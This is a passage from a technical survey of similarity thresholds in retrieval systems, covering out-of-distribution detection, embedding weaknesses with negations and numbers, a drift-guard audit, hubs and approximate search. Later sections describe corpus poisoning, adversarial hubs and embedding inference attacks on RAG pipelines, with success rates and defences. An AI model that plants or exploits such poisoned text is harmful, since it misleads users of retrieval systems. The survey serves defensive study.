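| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours with contrastive training (2022) | 11.1% | 38.8% |
| ImageNet | Mahalanobis on scaled embeddings, one ConvNeXt V2 network (2025) | 11.9% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | *TINS* (2026) | 2.9% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | *AOE* (2026) | 10.6% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | *AOE* (2026) | 46.1% | 30.1% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern, probably because training with outliers helps most with detecting inputs that resemble those outliers, and the far test sets may resemble them less than the near ones do.

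Plain distance has compared well with newer detectors. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.862 for nearest neighbours over four image benchmarks, and 0.879 for the best new method. These averages combine near and far cases.

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the difficulty with near cases to training examples whose embeddings have extreme values in certain coordinates. In those coordinates, these embeddings can lie closer to near-case images than to ordinary familiar ones. Limiting the extreme values lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's false acceptance rate by 5.65 percentage points on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs.

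Liu and colleagues call iNaturalist a near case, but *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists it as far under version 1.5 of OpenOOD. These labels reflect how researchers classify test sets and do not measure distance. In Müller and Hein's results, the ConvNeXt V2 network in the table accepted 1.3% of iNaturalist images but 26.5% of images from Textures, which both papers call far.

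How hard it is to detect unfamiliar inputs can also depend on which dataset is the reference. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested classifier confidence combined with distance to class centres. Adding the distance helped on every CIFAR test except the one where a network trained on CIFAR-100 was given CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-100's many narrow classes cover much of what CIFAR-10's broad classes contain, so the unfamiliar images lie among the familiar ones.

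### Near and far cases in text

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) makes the same distinction between near and far cases for text. The unfamiliar text comes from a different dataset in the far cases, and from the same dataset but with a different topic or intent in the near cases. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses four grades of unfamiliar input, from other intents within the same category to meaningless generated text.

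Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured both ends of this range with RoBERTa, a language model. With sentences from film reviews as the reference data, nearest-neighbour distance detected newsgroup posts with an AUROC of 0.924. The AUROC fell to 0.571 when the reference data were newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar inputs were posts from a held-out group about Macintosh hardware. Yet a linear classifier trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar posts reached 0.91 with the same kind of embedding, so the embeddings contained a difference that distance from the reference data largely missed.

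Text from a very different source can also lie close to the reference data. *AP-OOD* (2026) used the Pile, a large and varied text collection, as the reference for a small language model. Nearest-neighbour distance detected Twitter posts with an AUROC of 0.815 but posts from the forum 4chan with an AUROC of 0.393, so the 4chan posts tended to lie closer to the reference data than other text from the Pile did.

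*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows that distance can rank inputs backward, with unfamiliar inputs tending to score as closer to the reference data than familiar ones. Saghir used features that summarise how a language model's internal state changes from layer to layer, with ordinary tweets as the reference data and hate speech as the unfamiliar input. Distance gave an AUROC of 0.444, where chance is 0.5, while a classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features reached 0.644.

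The reason is that a group's average squared distance from the reference centre has two parts:

average squared distance = (distance of the group's own centre)² + spread around that centre

If familiar texts are centred on the reference point with a spread of 4, their average distance from it is 4. An unfamiliar group centred one unit away with a spread of 1 has an average distance of only 2, so it appears more familiar. Hate speech showed this reversal because its centre was further away but its texts clustered more tightly. When Saghir artificially gave both groups equal spread, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. The reversal affects only some kinds of text, and the same distance ranked spam in the right direction.

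A detector with a respectable AUROC may still have no usable threshold. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applied nearest neighbours to text embeddings to detect toxic content and obtained AUROCs of roughly 0.80 to 0.84. But at thresholds that limited one kind of error to 5%, the rate of the other kind typically exceeded 80%.

### The "wrong questions" objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better distance formulas will not solve the problem. A distance-based detector tests whether an input's features are unusual for the network, not whether the input came from a different source. They give two reasons why one can be true without the other.

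One reason distance can miss an unfamiliar input is that the network may never have learned the features that would separate it from the training data. In one experiment, a network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified them with 95% accuracy. But telling a cat from a truck doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and when the network was shown dogs, their embeddings almost completely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5.

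To estimate how common such overlap is, they trained a linear classifier on labelled familiar and unfamiliar embeddings from four ImageNet networks. No real detector has those labels, so they treated the classifier's remaining error as a lower bound on the error of any method that uses the embeddings. On the harder test sets, the classifier could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar embeddings. It did better with embeddings from larger networks, but its error on a near test set stayed above 5% even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data. This bound strictly applies only to linear classifiers, since a more flexible one might find a difference that a linear one misses.

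The other reason is that the best way to measure distance depends on the unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues used labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar data to find the embedding directions that mattered most for telling them apart, then computed Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar source made detection worse on others, and a designer who has only reference data can't know which directions to keep.

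The same problem affects density. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar curve, so any density threshold accepts both or rejects both. Yet 2 is about seven times as likely under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar curve as under the unfamiliar one. More reference data would not help, because the familiar curve is already known exactly in this example. The 2022 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that unfamiliar data are spread evenly, which is not the case here.

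Balachandran accepts that a classifier trained with labels can outperform the best detector without them, but finds the gap modest in most cases. The difference in AUROC was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and between 0.02 and 0.10 in most near cases. The largest difference was 0.29, for the Macintosh newsgroup. One apparent failure came from a flaw in the test. In a benchmark of scanned documents, the network had trained on the supposedly unfamiliar class, and examples of that class were still in the reference data. Removing the class from both the training data and the reference data raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 0.634 to 0.924.

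*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a network trained on a single kind of data, such as medical images, discards the information needed to recognize an input of another kind. Its partial remedy is to add features from a model trained more broadly. This weakens the cats and dogs example as an argument against general-purpose embedding models, which learn from many kinds of text. However, the remedy doesn't help a designer decide which directions matter. Cosine similarity compares whole embeddings by one fixed formula, so it cannot give extra weight to the model number when a user queries the washing-machine manual about the Model 400.

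### From unfamiliar inputs to unanswerable questions

To use this research in support of a retrieval threshold, one has to accept three claims:

1. Questions foreign to the corpus land far from every passage.
2. Questions that the corpus covers land near some passage.
3. A question that lands near a passage can be answered from the corpus.

The far cases support the claim about foreign questions, and so does work on chatbots, which is closer to retrieval. Talur and colleagues detected out-of-scope requests with an AUROC of 0.96, using ten examples for each of 150 intents. They compared requests with other requests rather than with passages, but the Harry Potter study compared questions with passages and also supports the claim.

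The distance from a foreign question to the nearest passage also depends on the size of the corpus. Talur and colleagues found that going from 3 known intents to 20 reduced the distance from an out-of-scope request to the nearest intent by 20%. With all 150, the average distance between in-scope and out-of-scope requests was 37% smaller. In a retrieval system with a fixed embedding model and exact search, adding passages can shorten the distance from a question to its nearest passage but never lengthen it. A threshold set for a small corpus will therefore let more foreign questions through as the corpus grows.

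In the image research, the reference images were the network's own training set, and contrastive training improved detection by packing each familiar class tightly together. A retrieval system's embedding model usually isn't trained on the corpus it embeds, so training probably hasn't grouped the passages of the washing-machine manual into compact clusters with empty space around them. The false acceptance rates from image research therefore don't predict how well a threshold will work on a particular corpus.

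Image detectors set the distance threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs count as near. A retrieval system can do the same only with a sample of answerable questions, because its corpus contains passages, and questions can be distributed differently from passages. A question may be six words long and a passage two hundred. If passages typically lie closer to each other than questions lie to the passages that answer them, a threshold that accepts 95% of passages could reject most answerable questions.

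Length alone can distort a detector's results. One score Saghir tested separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when the messages were of similar length.

Even with the right sample, covered questions may not be close enough to be accepted. The loosest Harry Potter setting accepted fewer than 95% of the book questions, and a looser one would have accepted at least as many unrelated questions.

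OOD research does not support the claim that near questions are answerable. An image classifier has an answer available for every familiar image, because each one belongs to a class that the network can choose. But a corpus may not contain the answer to a familiar question, as with the question about the noise of the spin cycle.

The formula behind the 2022 theorem shows what follows for a distance threshold. Consider only questions on the corpus's subject, and let π be the share that it can answer. Write a(z) for the density of the answerable questions around the point z, and u(z) for the density of the unanswerable ones. Then

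P(answerable | z) = π a(z) / [π a(z) + (1 − π) u(z)]

The theorem assumes that the inputs to reject never fall where the accepted ones are dense. Questions with a missing fact violate this assumption because they fall in the same places as answerable questions. If the two densities are equal everywhere, they cancel, and the probability is π at every distance. Distance may still give a weak signal in real collections, as the "adjacent" Harry Potter questions suggest.

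Better detection of unfamiliar subjects helps little with this. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and the manual contains the answers to 700. Another 200 are about the machine but have no answer in the manual, and 100 are about something else. Without a threshold, 30% of the questions that reach the language model have no answer in the manual.

If a threshold accepts 95% of the questions about the machine, whether or not the manual answers them, and 10% of the rest, it lets through 665 answerable questions, 190 with missing facts and 10 on other subjects. Of these accepted questions, 23% have no answer in the manual. A perfect detector of other subjects would stop the last 10, but 22% of the remaining questions would still have no answer. Tightening the threshold until it refused half of the questions with missing facts would also make it refuse half of the answerable ones, so the figure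 would stay at 22%.

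## What text similarity measures, and how it can mislead or be manipulated

The example of the 1,000 questions assumed that answerable and unanswerable questions about the washing machine are equally close to its manual. Whether they are depends on which texts the embedding model learned to place close together during training.

### What contrastive training rewards

Developers usually train retrieval models on pairs, each consisting of a question and a passage that answers it. For any one question, the other passages in the same training batch serve as wrong answers. A common loss for this, called InfoNCE, is

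loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/t) / (exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(s⁻/t)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the question and its own passage, each s⁻ is its similarity to a wrong passage, and t is a small constant. Lowering the loss pulls the right pair together and pushes the wrong pairs apart.

How much the model learns from a question depends on the wrong passages in the batch. Suppose t is 0.05, the right passage scores 0.80, and 100 passages on unrelated subjects score 0.30. The loss is then about 0.005. Recognising the subject is enough to get it that low, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from this question. If the batch also includes a passage that is identical to the right one except for the washing machine's model number, and that passage scores 0.79, the loss rises to 0.60. Training strongly favours encoding the model number only when the batch contains a near copy like this. Developers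 add difficult wrong passages to their training data, but they can't supply a near copy for every date, quantity and condition that a user might care about.

Shared wording is another shortcut, because a passage that answers a question often repeats the question's words. A model trained this way therefore gives a high score to a passage with the right subject and vocabulary, even if the passage doesn't meet the one condition the user specified. It may also give a low score to a passage if the reader has to infer the answer from it.

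Embedding models capture numerical details poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could retrieve text by its numerical details. They averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was highest for decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and no better than guessing for four-digit integers. The paper attributes this to training that concentrates on the meaning of whole sentences and paragraphs and often overlooks such small details.

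### Negations and exclusions

A negation can reverse a passage's meaning while changing very little of its text. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) took documents that supported a claim and had a language model rewrite only the supporting words, so that each document supported the opposite. In one document, about a child's white blood cell count, "will return to normal" became "often remains elevated". They then compared how three search methods scored the two versions for the same query, using 28,952 to 47,054 pairs per method.

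The embedding model Qwen3 scored the original higher in 56.0% of pairs, and a model from Jina did so in 52.2%, where choosing at random would give 50%. The size of the difference matters more for a threshold. The two versions' scores typically differed by about 0.01, so nearly any cut-off would accept both or reject both.

BM25, an older method that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs. With the smallest edits, which changed less than 2% of the text, the figure was 83.9%. BM25 ignores meaning, so the difference probably arose because the edits removed words that the query contained or made the documents slightly longer, which BM25 penalises. The original isn't always the better result, because the queries ask for information on a topic and a document on either side of the question may be useful. The experiment shows that embeddings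 barely reflect the reversal, but it doesn't show that they retrieve the wrong document.

Some queries name a subject to exclude. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) tested 3,452 such queries, including a request for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". With four embedding models and a corpus of 90,406 documents, the top five results included the document about the excluded subject for 73% to 89% of queries. Mentioning Dayton brings the query closer to documents about Dayton, and the word "without" does little to prevent this.

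Their remedy is to have a language model extract the excluded subject, then subtract a fraction β of each document's similarity to that subject from its score. With β = 0.3, the excluded document reached the top five for 39% to 54% of queries, and the share of queries with the right document in the top five fell by less than one percentage point. At β = 1, the excluded document appeared in 3% to 4% of result lists, but the right one appeared in 78% to 84%, down from about 94%. The penalty also lowers the scores of right documents that mention the excluded subject in passing or closely resemble the excluded document. The adjusted score is no longer a similarity, so a threshold chosen for the original scores would not apply to it.

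### An audit of similarity thresholds

Developers also use similarity thresholds to check whether two texts mean the same thing. For example, a system of AI agents may rewrite its instructions as it works, and a "drift guard" raises an alarm if the new version is too different from the old one. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited one such guard and several related checks. Like single-threshold abstention, these checks compare a similarity score with a fixed threshold.

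Shared wording can mislead because people often reverse an instruction by changing one word but restate it by changing nearly all of them. Frias measured shared wording as the number of distinct words two texts have in common, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original instruction, while natural restatements had only about 0.06.

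Frias paired each instruction with four variants to separate meaning from wording. The table shows invented variants of the instruction "Run the drum-clean programme without detergent". The overlap is 0.71 for both variants in the first column and 0.08 for both in the second.

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Run the drum-clean programme without soap. | Leave the soap out when you clean the drum. |
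| Opposite decision | Run the drum-clean programme with detergent. | Put soap in when you clean the drum. |

A naive test compares the natural cases, the bottom left and the top right. Frias ran this test with nine embedding model configurations on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the AUROC was exactly 0, so every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement. Comparing variants within the same column, where wording no longer indicates whether the meaning was reversed, raised the AUROC to between 0.440 and 0.815 across configurations and tasks. Embeddings are therefore more sensitive to meaning than the naive test suggests, but a deployed check is most likely to encounter the natural cases.

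The deployed drift guard raised an alarm when cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that broke an instruction's meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two sentences had a similarity of 0.96. The lowest similarity for any of the 56 was 0.83, so the threshold was far too low. The guard raised no alarm for the 15 faithful rewrites either.

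A better threshold would have helped very little. Frias used balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faithful texts accepted and unfaithful texts rejected. A check that accepts everything scores 0.5, and even thresholds tuned on the test data reached only 0.573 on one set of edits and 0.550 on the other. The guard did worst on edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity. Its AUROC was below 0.2 for both, so these harmful edits usually scored higher than the faithful rewrites.

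Frias also took five cut-offs from existing software and published recommendations, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, and applied them to all nine configurations. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. The 0.95 cut-off is the default in a LangChain filter that removes redundant documents. On Frias's texts, this filter removed the disagreeing document in 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the embedding model. A filter like this could delete the passage giving a 7 kg limit for cotton because it closely resembles the one giving 8 kg, and the contradiction would never reach the language model.

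The two strongest configurations, based on the models bge and mxbai, did much better when wording was held constant. Their AUROC for separating reversals from paraphrases with equally close wording was 0.79 to 0.90. Their scores are informative, but the best cut-off depends on the amount of shared wording, which the check doesn't measure. The configuration in the deployed guard had an AUROC of 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, so its scores contained hardly any information that a cut-off could use.

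Simple repairs did not work reliably. Frias used the paired variants to fit a rule combining similarity with word overlap, then applied it unchanged to the two sets of edits used to test the drift guard. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one set but 0.533 on the other, which was written in a separate session. Replacing the guard's embedding model with mxbai gave 0.433 on that second set.

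The audit has only ten pairs per task in each cell of the design, so most results for a single configuration could be due to chance. Only one annotator labelled the pairs, and one language model generated the texts, which are mainly short software and clinical instructions. Only one deployed system received a full audit.

The audit also compares statements with statements, whereas retrieval compares questions with passages. If a user asks whether to put detergent in the drum-clean programme, a passage that says yes and one that says no both answer the question, so a search engine should rank both highly. The audit is more relevant when the question contains a condition, as in "Which programmes run without detergent?". Passages about programmes that need detergent will then score well even though they don't answer the question.

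### Distances in many dimensions

Another criticism of similarity scores concerns geometry rather than language. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, argues that distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because all points end up nearly the same distance from one another.

To see why, take two random points x and y with m independent coordinates. Their squared distance is a sum of m terms, (xᵢ − yᵢ)², each with mean μ and variance σ². The sum has mean mμ and standard deviation σ√m, so its spread relative to its mean is σ/(μ√m). Taking the square root to get the distance itself halves the relative spread:

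standard deviation of distance / average distance ≈ σ / (2μ√m)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as m grows. If every coordinate follows a standard bell curve, then μ = 2 and σ² = 8. The average distance is then about 24.5 in 300 dimensions and about 141 in 10,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

Relative contrast measures this effect on a search as the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest distance. If the nearest and farthest distances are four standard deviations below and above the average, relative contrast is about 0.39 in 300 dimensions and 0.06 in 10,000. Cosine similarity behaves the same way. If coordinates are independent and centred on zero, the cosines of random pairs in m dimensions cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, which is 0.03 for 1,024 dimensions.

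Lopez Fune simulated nearest-neighbour search with 500 points drawn from several distributions in up to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimensions increased, the gap between the best candidate and the others narrowed, and small disturbances changed the nearest neighbour more often. In a simplified simulation of RAG, the search also found the relevant items less often.

Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, so they vary in fewer independent ways than their length suggests. Suppose they have variance λᵢ along each of m perpendicular directions. The calculation for the cosine then gives a standard deviation of about 1/√m_eff, where

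m_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

is the effective number of dimensions. If all the variances are equal, m_eff is m. But if an embedding of 1,024 numbers has a variance of 1 in 50 directions and 0.01 in the other 974, m_eff is only about 71. The standard deviation of the cosine is then 0.12, four times as large as for independent coordinates.

Measurements on language models fit this account, though not perfectly. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, compared the vectors that five language models produce for fragments of text. The distances between these vectors concentrated, but less tightly than in the bell-curve case. In three of the five models, the distances between vectors for single vocabulary items did not concentrate.

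Training also moves a relevant passage towards the questions it answers, so it is not a random point. If unrelated passages all score within a few hundredths of zero, a relevant one at 0.5 is easy to spot, so concentration among unrelated passages can even help a threshold. However, embeddings often share a common direction, which raises every cosine. In Lopez Fune's simulations, when the coordinates have a positive average, unrelated points keep a high similarity however many dimensions there are. Subtracting the average removes this effect, but a system that skips this step may give unrelated passages misleadingly high scores.

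A theoretical result from the same year points the other way. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) start from a table of which passages are relevant to which queries. They look for unit-length embeddings and a cut-off τ such that every relevant pair scores at least τ + γ and every irrelevant pair at most τ − γ. The margin γ measures how far scores can shift before a pair could cross the cut-off. Because τ is the same for all queries, a single threshold would work perfectly with these embeddings.

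If each query has at most k relevant passages out of n, a margin of about 1/(2√k) is possible. Bangachev and colleagues prove that embeddings can come close to the best possible margin with a number of dimensions proportional to k log n. For k = 5, the margin is about 0.2 regardless of corpus size, and going from a million passages to a billion increases the required dimensions by only half.

Lopez Fune's simulation and the theorem are compatible because the simulation uses random points, while the theorem concerns the best possible arrangement. The theorem allows the embeddings to be chosen freely for a known list of queries, but a real model has to compute them from text, including for new questions, so the theorem doesn't predict how well any particular model will do. It shows that a shortage of dimensions need not be what makes a single threshold fail.

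The choice of training loss may matter more. InfoNCE compares the passages for one question with each other, so adding 0.1 to every similarity for that question leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 0.7 therefore need not mean the same thing for two questions. The sigmoid loss instead compares each pair's similarity with a common cut-off. Bangachev and colleagues trained freely chosen embeddings with both losses, with two relevant items per query. With the sigmoid loss, training found a working arrangement in close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of items. With InfoNCE, it needed more dimensions as the number of items grew. They did not test this on real text.

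### Hubs

High-dimensional spaces also tend to contain hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. If a search returns the top k of n passages, the average passage appears in the results for k/n of queries, and a hub appears for far more.

For unit-length embeddings, the average similarity of a passage p over all queries is μ_q · p, where μ_q is the average query embedding. A passage that points in the direction of μ_q therefore starts with an advantage for every query. If the other passages have similar scores, this advantage can rank it first for questions it has little to do with. It also raises the top score for those questions, so they are more likely to pass a threshold.

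Nielsen and colleagues found such hubs among the text fragments they compared, and the hubs' neighbours often had quite different meanings. In retrieval, the problem depends partly on how a model condenses a text into one vector. *HypRAG* (2026) measured this with 100,000 web passages from MS MARCO, a collection built from real search queries. With one common method, 97% of the passages never appeared in the top ten for any of 6,980 queries. At least 30% had to be left out, because 6,980 lists of ten can hold at most 69,800 different passages. The rest were left out because the lists repeated the same passages.

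An adversary can create much stronger hubs than those that occur naturally. In one test in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), which covers images and audio, a single adversarial item ranked first for 21,136 queries, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The gap varied greatly with the data and the model, and was only 1.9-fold in the most resistant case.

According to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), hubs in text and other collections typically appear in the results for 20% to 50% of queries or more, compared with 2% to 5% for normal documents. The figure for normal documents can't apply to large collections, because with 100,000 passages and ten results per query, the average passage appears for 0.01% of queries.

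This difference makes adversarial hubs fairly easy to detect. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) check each new document before it enters the corpus by counting how many of 5,571 test queries would rank it in the top ten. They hold the document back if the count is too high. With 100,000 documents in the corpus, they set the limit at about four queries, so that the check would hold back roughly 1% of ordinary documents.

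At that limit, the check caught all the adversarial hubs in the main test and an average of 91% in a harder test where the attacker had to produce text, not just an embedding. It also stopped 86% of natural hubs, which Pathak and Sharma defined as the 1% of documents that the search returned most often. The count alone doesn't distinguish a planted hub from a useful document that happens to be a hub, so someone has to check where the document came from. General overviews and definitions were not hubs and passed as easily as random documents, although one might expect them to match everything.

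### Text planted in the corpus

Many corpora include text from outsiders, such as web pages, customer reviews or support tickets. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds text that lies close to chosen questions in embedding space. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no control over the question or the search engine, and that the planted text can displace legitimate evidence before the language model reads anything.

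A similarity threshold does not protect against planted text, because planted text succeeds by scoring high. Planted text can even do more damage in a system with a threshold. If the corpus has nothing on a question, the system might correctly abstain because the top score is low, but a planted passage raises that score and the system answers from it.

How often poisoning works depends on the embedding model. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) added 10 or 50 adversarial texts to corpora of millions of documents. They assumed the worst case, an attacker with full access to the embedding model. They tested with queries that had not been used to prepare the texts, and counted an attack as successful for a query if at least one adversarial text reached the top 20 results. The table shows the success rates with 50 texts for five of the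 eight models, on three standard sets of questions.

| Embedding model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever, the oldest of these models, does badly partly because it ranks by the dot product without scaling embeddings to length 1, so a text can rank higher by having a longer embedding. Cosine similarity removes that advantage. The other differences between the models are harder to explain, and the study does not establish why every attempt against GTE failed.

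The adversarial texts were mostly meaningless strings of word fragments from several languages. A person would reject them at a glance, yet some models placed them among the closest matches in a corpus of millions. Texts made for one model succeeded against another less than 1% of the time in every case. This result may not apply to an adversary who can build a good copy of the target model, which the study did not test.

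Measured attack success rates also depend on what counts as success and on the rest of the system. In *RAGuard* (2026), attacks on ordinary embedding search succeeded for 2.9% to 10.1% of Natural Questions queries, based on only 33 to 190 queries per condition. Poisoning at the 10% level also reduced the share of relevant passages in the top five from 28.2% to 25.9%. Training the search model on adversarial examples lowered the attack success rate at that level from 10.1% to 7.2%, and a further layer of defence stopped every measured attack with almost no loss in retrieval quality.

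*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that earlier attacks are far less effective when a system splits documents into passages and reranks the results, as many real systems do. An attack designed for those stages succeeded much more often, so these stages can't be relied on as a defence. The rates for search alone are therefore poor estimates of the risk to a complete system. They still show that a high score isn't evidence that a passage is trustworthy, since the score measures only how well the text matches the question.

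### A similarity cut-off as a security measure

A similarity cut-off can hinder at least one attack, embedding inference, in which an outsider tries to work out which embedding model a search system uses by looking at the documents it returns. Knowing the model makes other attacks easier, including poisoning. Meaningless queries can be especially revealing, because different models return different documents for them. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) tested a defence that discards every document below a minimum similarity.

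A cut-off of 0.25 made almost no difference. At 0.50, none of the hand-made queries, such as random strings of letters, could still identify the model. The number of ordinary questions that identified it fell from 1,249 to 580 at 0.50, and to 8 at 0.75.

How much ordinary searches worsened depended on the embedding model. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO. This is the average across searches of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, counting 0 if none is in the top ten. The last column shows how many of the top 1,000 passages remained, on average, at the strictest cut-off.

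| Embedding model | No cut-off | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Passages left at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 998.6 |
| gtr-t5-base | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 36.8 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 11.9 |
| LaBSE | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

LaBSE, a model trained to match sentences with their translations, did poorly at this task even without a cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.60 removed most of the performance it had. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the same cut-off barely changed the results in the table but reduced the share of relevant passages found in the top 1,000 from 97% to 82%. That loss matters little to a system that reads only the first few passages, but more to one that passes a long list to a reranker.

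With e5-large-v2, a cut-off of 0.75 does not harm retrieval because it removes almost no passages. The last column suggests that it therefore offers little defence. MS MARCO has about one labelled relevant passage per query, so nearly all of the 998.6 passages that remain are probably irrelevant. A similarity of 0.75 does not indicate that a passage is relevant with this model. With LaBSE, almost no relevant passage reaches that score.

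## How approximate search changes the measured distance

A threshold on the top score is meant to test the score of the nearest passage. The search is certain to find that passage only if it compares the question with every passage in the corpus, as Shanivendra's tax system does with its 10,491. This exact search slows down as the corpus grows, so production systems use approximate nearest-neighbour (ANN) search, which *RAG-Stack* (2026) describes as pruning most candidates to save time. If the search skips the nearest passage, the system compares another passage's score with the threshold.

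The usual measure of accuracy is recall@k, the share of the true k nearest passages that the search returns. Recall@k depends only on distance, so a search can have perfect recall and still return nothing that answers the question.

### Graph and partition indexes

Before any question arrives, the system organises the embeddings into an index, which determines which passages a search can skip. A graph index, such as HNSW or DiskANN, links each passage to a limited number of others, mostly near ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Graph Construction with Learned Matrices for Cross-Modal Vector Search*, describe the standard search:

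1. Start a candidate list with one entry passage.
2. Take the closest candidate whose links the search hasn't yet followed, and compute the question's distance to every new passage it links to.
3. Add those passages to the list, then keep only the L closest.
4. Repeat until no candidate on the list has unfollowed links, and return the k closest.

The search width L, called efSearch in HNSW and Ls in DiskANN, sets how many candidates the search retains. In HNSW, the search first crosses sparser upper layers to find a good entry point. If all the links from its candidates lead to passages farther from the question, the search can stop before it reaches the part of the graph that contains the nearest passage. A larger L retains more candidates, any of which might lead there, but the search must compute more distances.

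A partition index, such as IVF, works differently:

1. In advance, a clustering algorithm divides the passages into partitions and computes the centre of each.
2. The search compares the question with all the centres and selects the closest partitions. Their number is usually called nprobe.
3. It computes the distance to every passage in those partitions and returns the k closest.

A search that probes only some partitions misses any near passage in the others. Probing more partitions makes a miss less likely, and probing all of them makes the search exact. *Towards Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 10 million image embeddings in 10,000 partitions. Probing one partition found at least one of the ten true nearest neighbours for 75% of queries, and probing eight did so for 98%.

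### The direction of the error

Let P be the set of all passages and V the set that the search inspects. If the search computes exact distances to the passages in V, the smallest distance it can return is

min over V of d(q, p) ≥ min over P of d(q, p)

because leaving passages out of a set cannot lower its minimum. The same holds further down the list. As Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, point out, the i-th returned distance is never smaller than the i-th true distance. If ŝ stands for a returned similarity score, then ŝ1 ≤ s1 and ŝk ≤ sk. A miss can make a question look farther from the corpus than it is, but never closer.

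Suppose the washing-machine manufacturer puts the manuals for all its products into one index of a million passages and sets the similarity threshold for answering at 0.75. A user asks how to remove the detergent drawer. The passage with the instructions has a similarity of 0.82, but the approximate search stops among passages about detergent doses, where the best score is 0.71. The system abstains, although an exact search would have found the instructions and their score would have passed the threshold.

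The opposite error cannot happen. If the returned score is at least 0.75, the true top score is too. Approximate search can therefore add refusals to those that exact search would produce, but it can't remove any. For a threshold τ, the share of queries with an added refusal is

P(s1 ≥ τ and ŝ1 < τ).

Some of these refusals will be correct by luck, because the passage the search missed didn't contain the answer either. The threshold also fails to catch smaller misses. If the best passage about detergent doses had scored 0.77, the system would have answered without the right instructions.

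Approximate search can widen or narrow the score gap, s1 − sk, which some systems use as a confidence signal. If a miss lowers the top score by e1 and the k-th score by ek, the gap changes by ek − e1. The table shows this for k = 3 and four passages with true scores of 0.82, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.71.

| Search | Returned scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.82, 0.74, 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Misses the nearest passage | 0.74, 0.72, 0.71 | 0.03 |
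| Misses the second nearest | 0.82, 0.72, 0.71 | 0.11 |

A search can widen the gap even when it misses the nearest passage. If the fourth passage scored 0.60 instead of 0.71, the gap in that search's results would be 0.14.

### Compressed vectors

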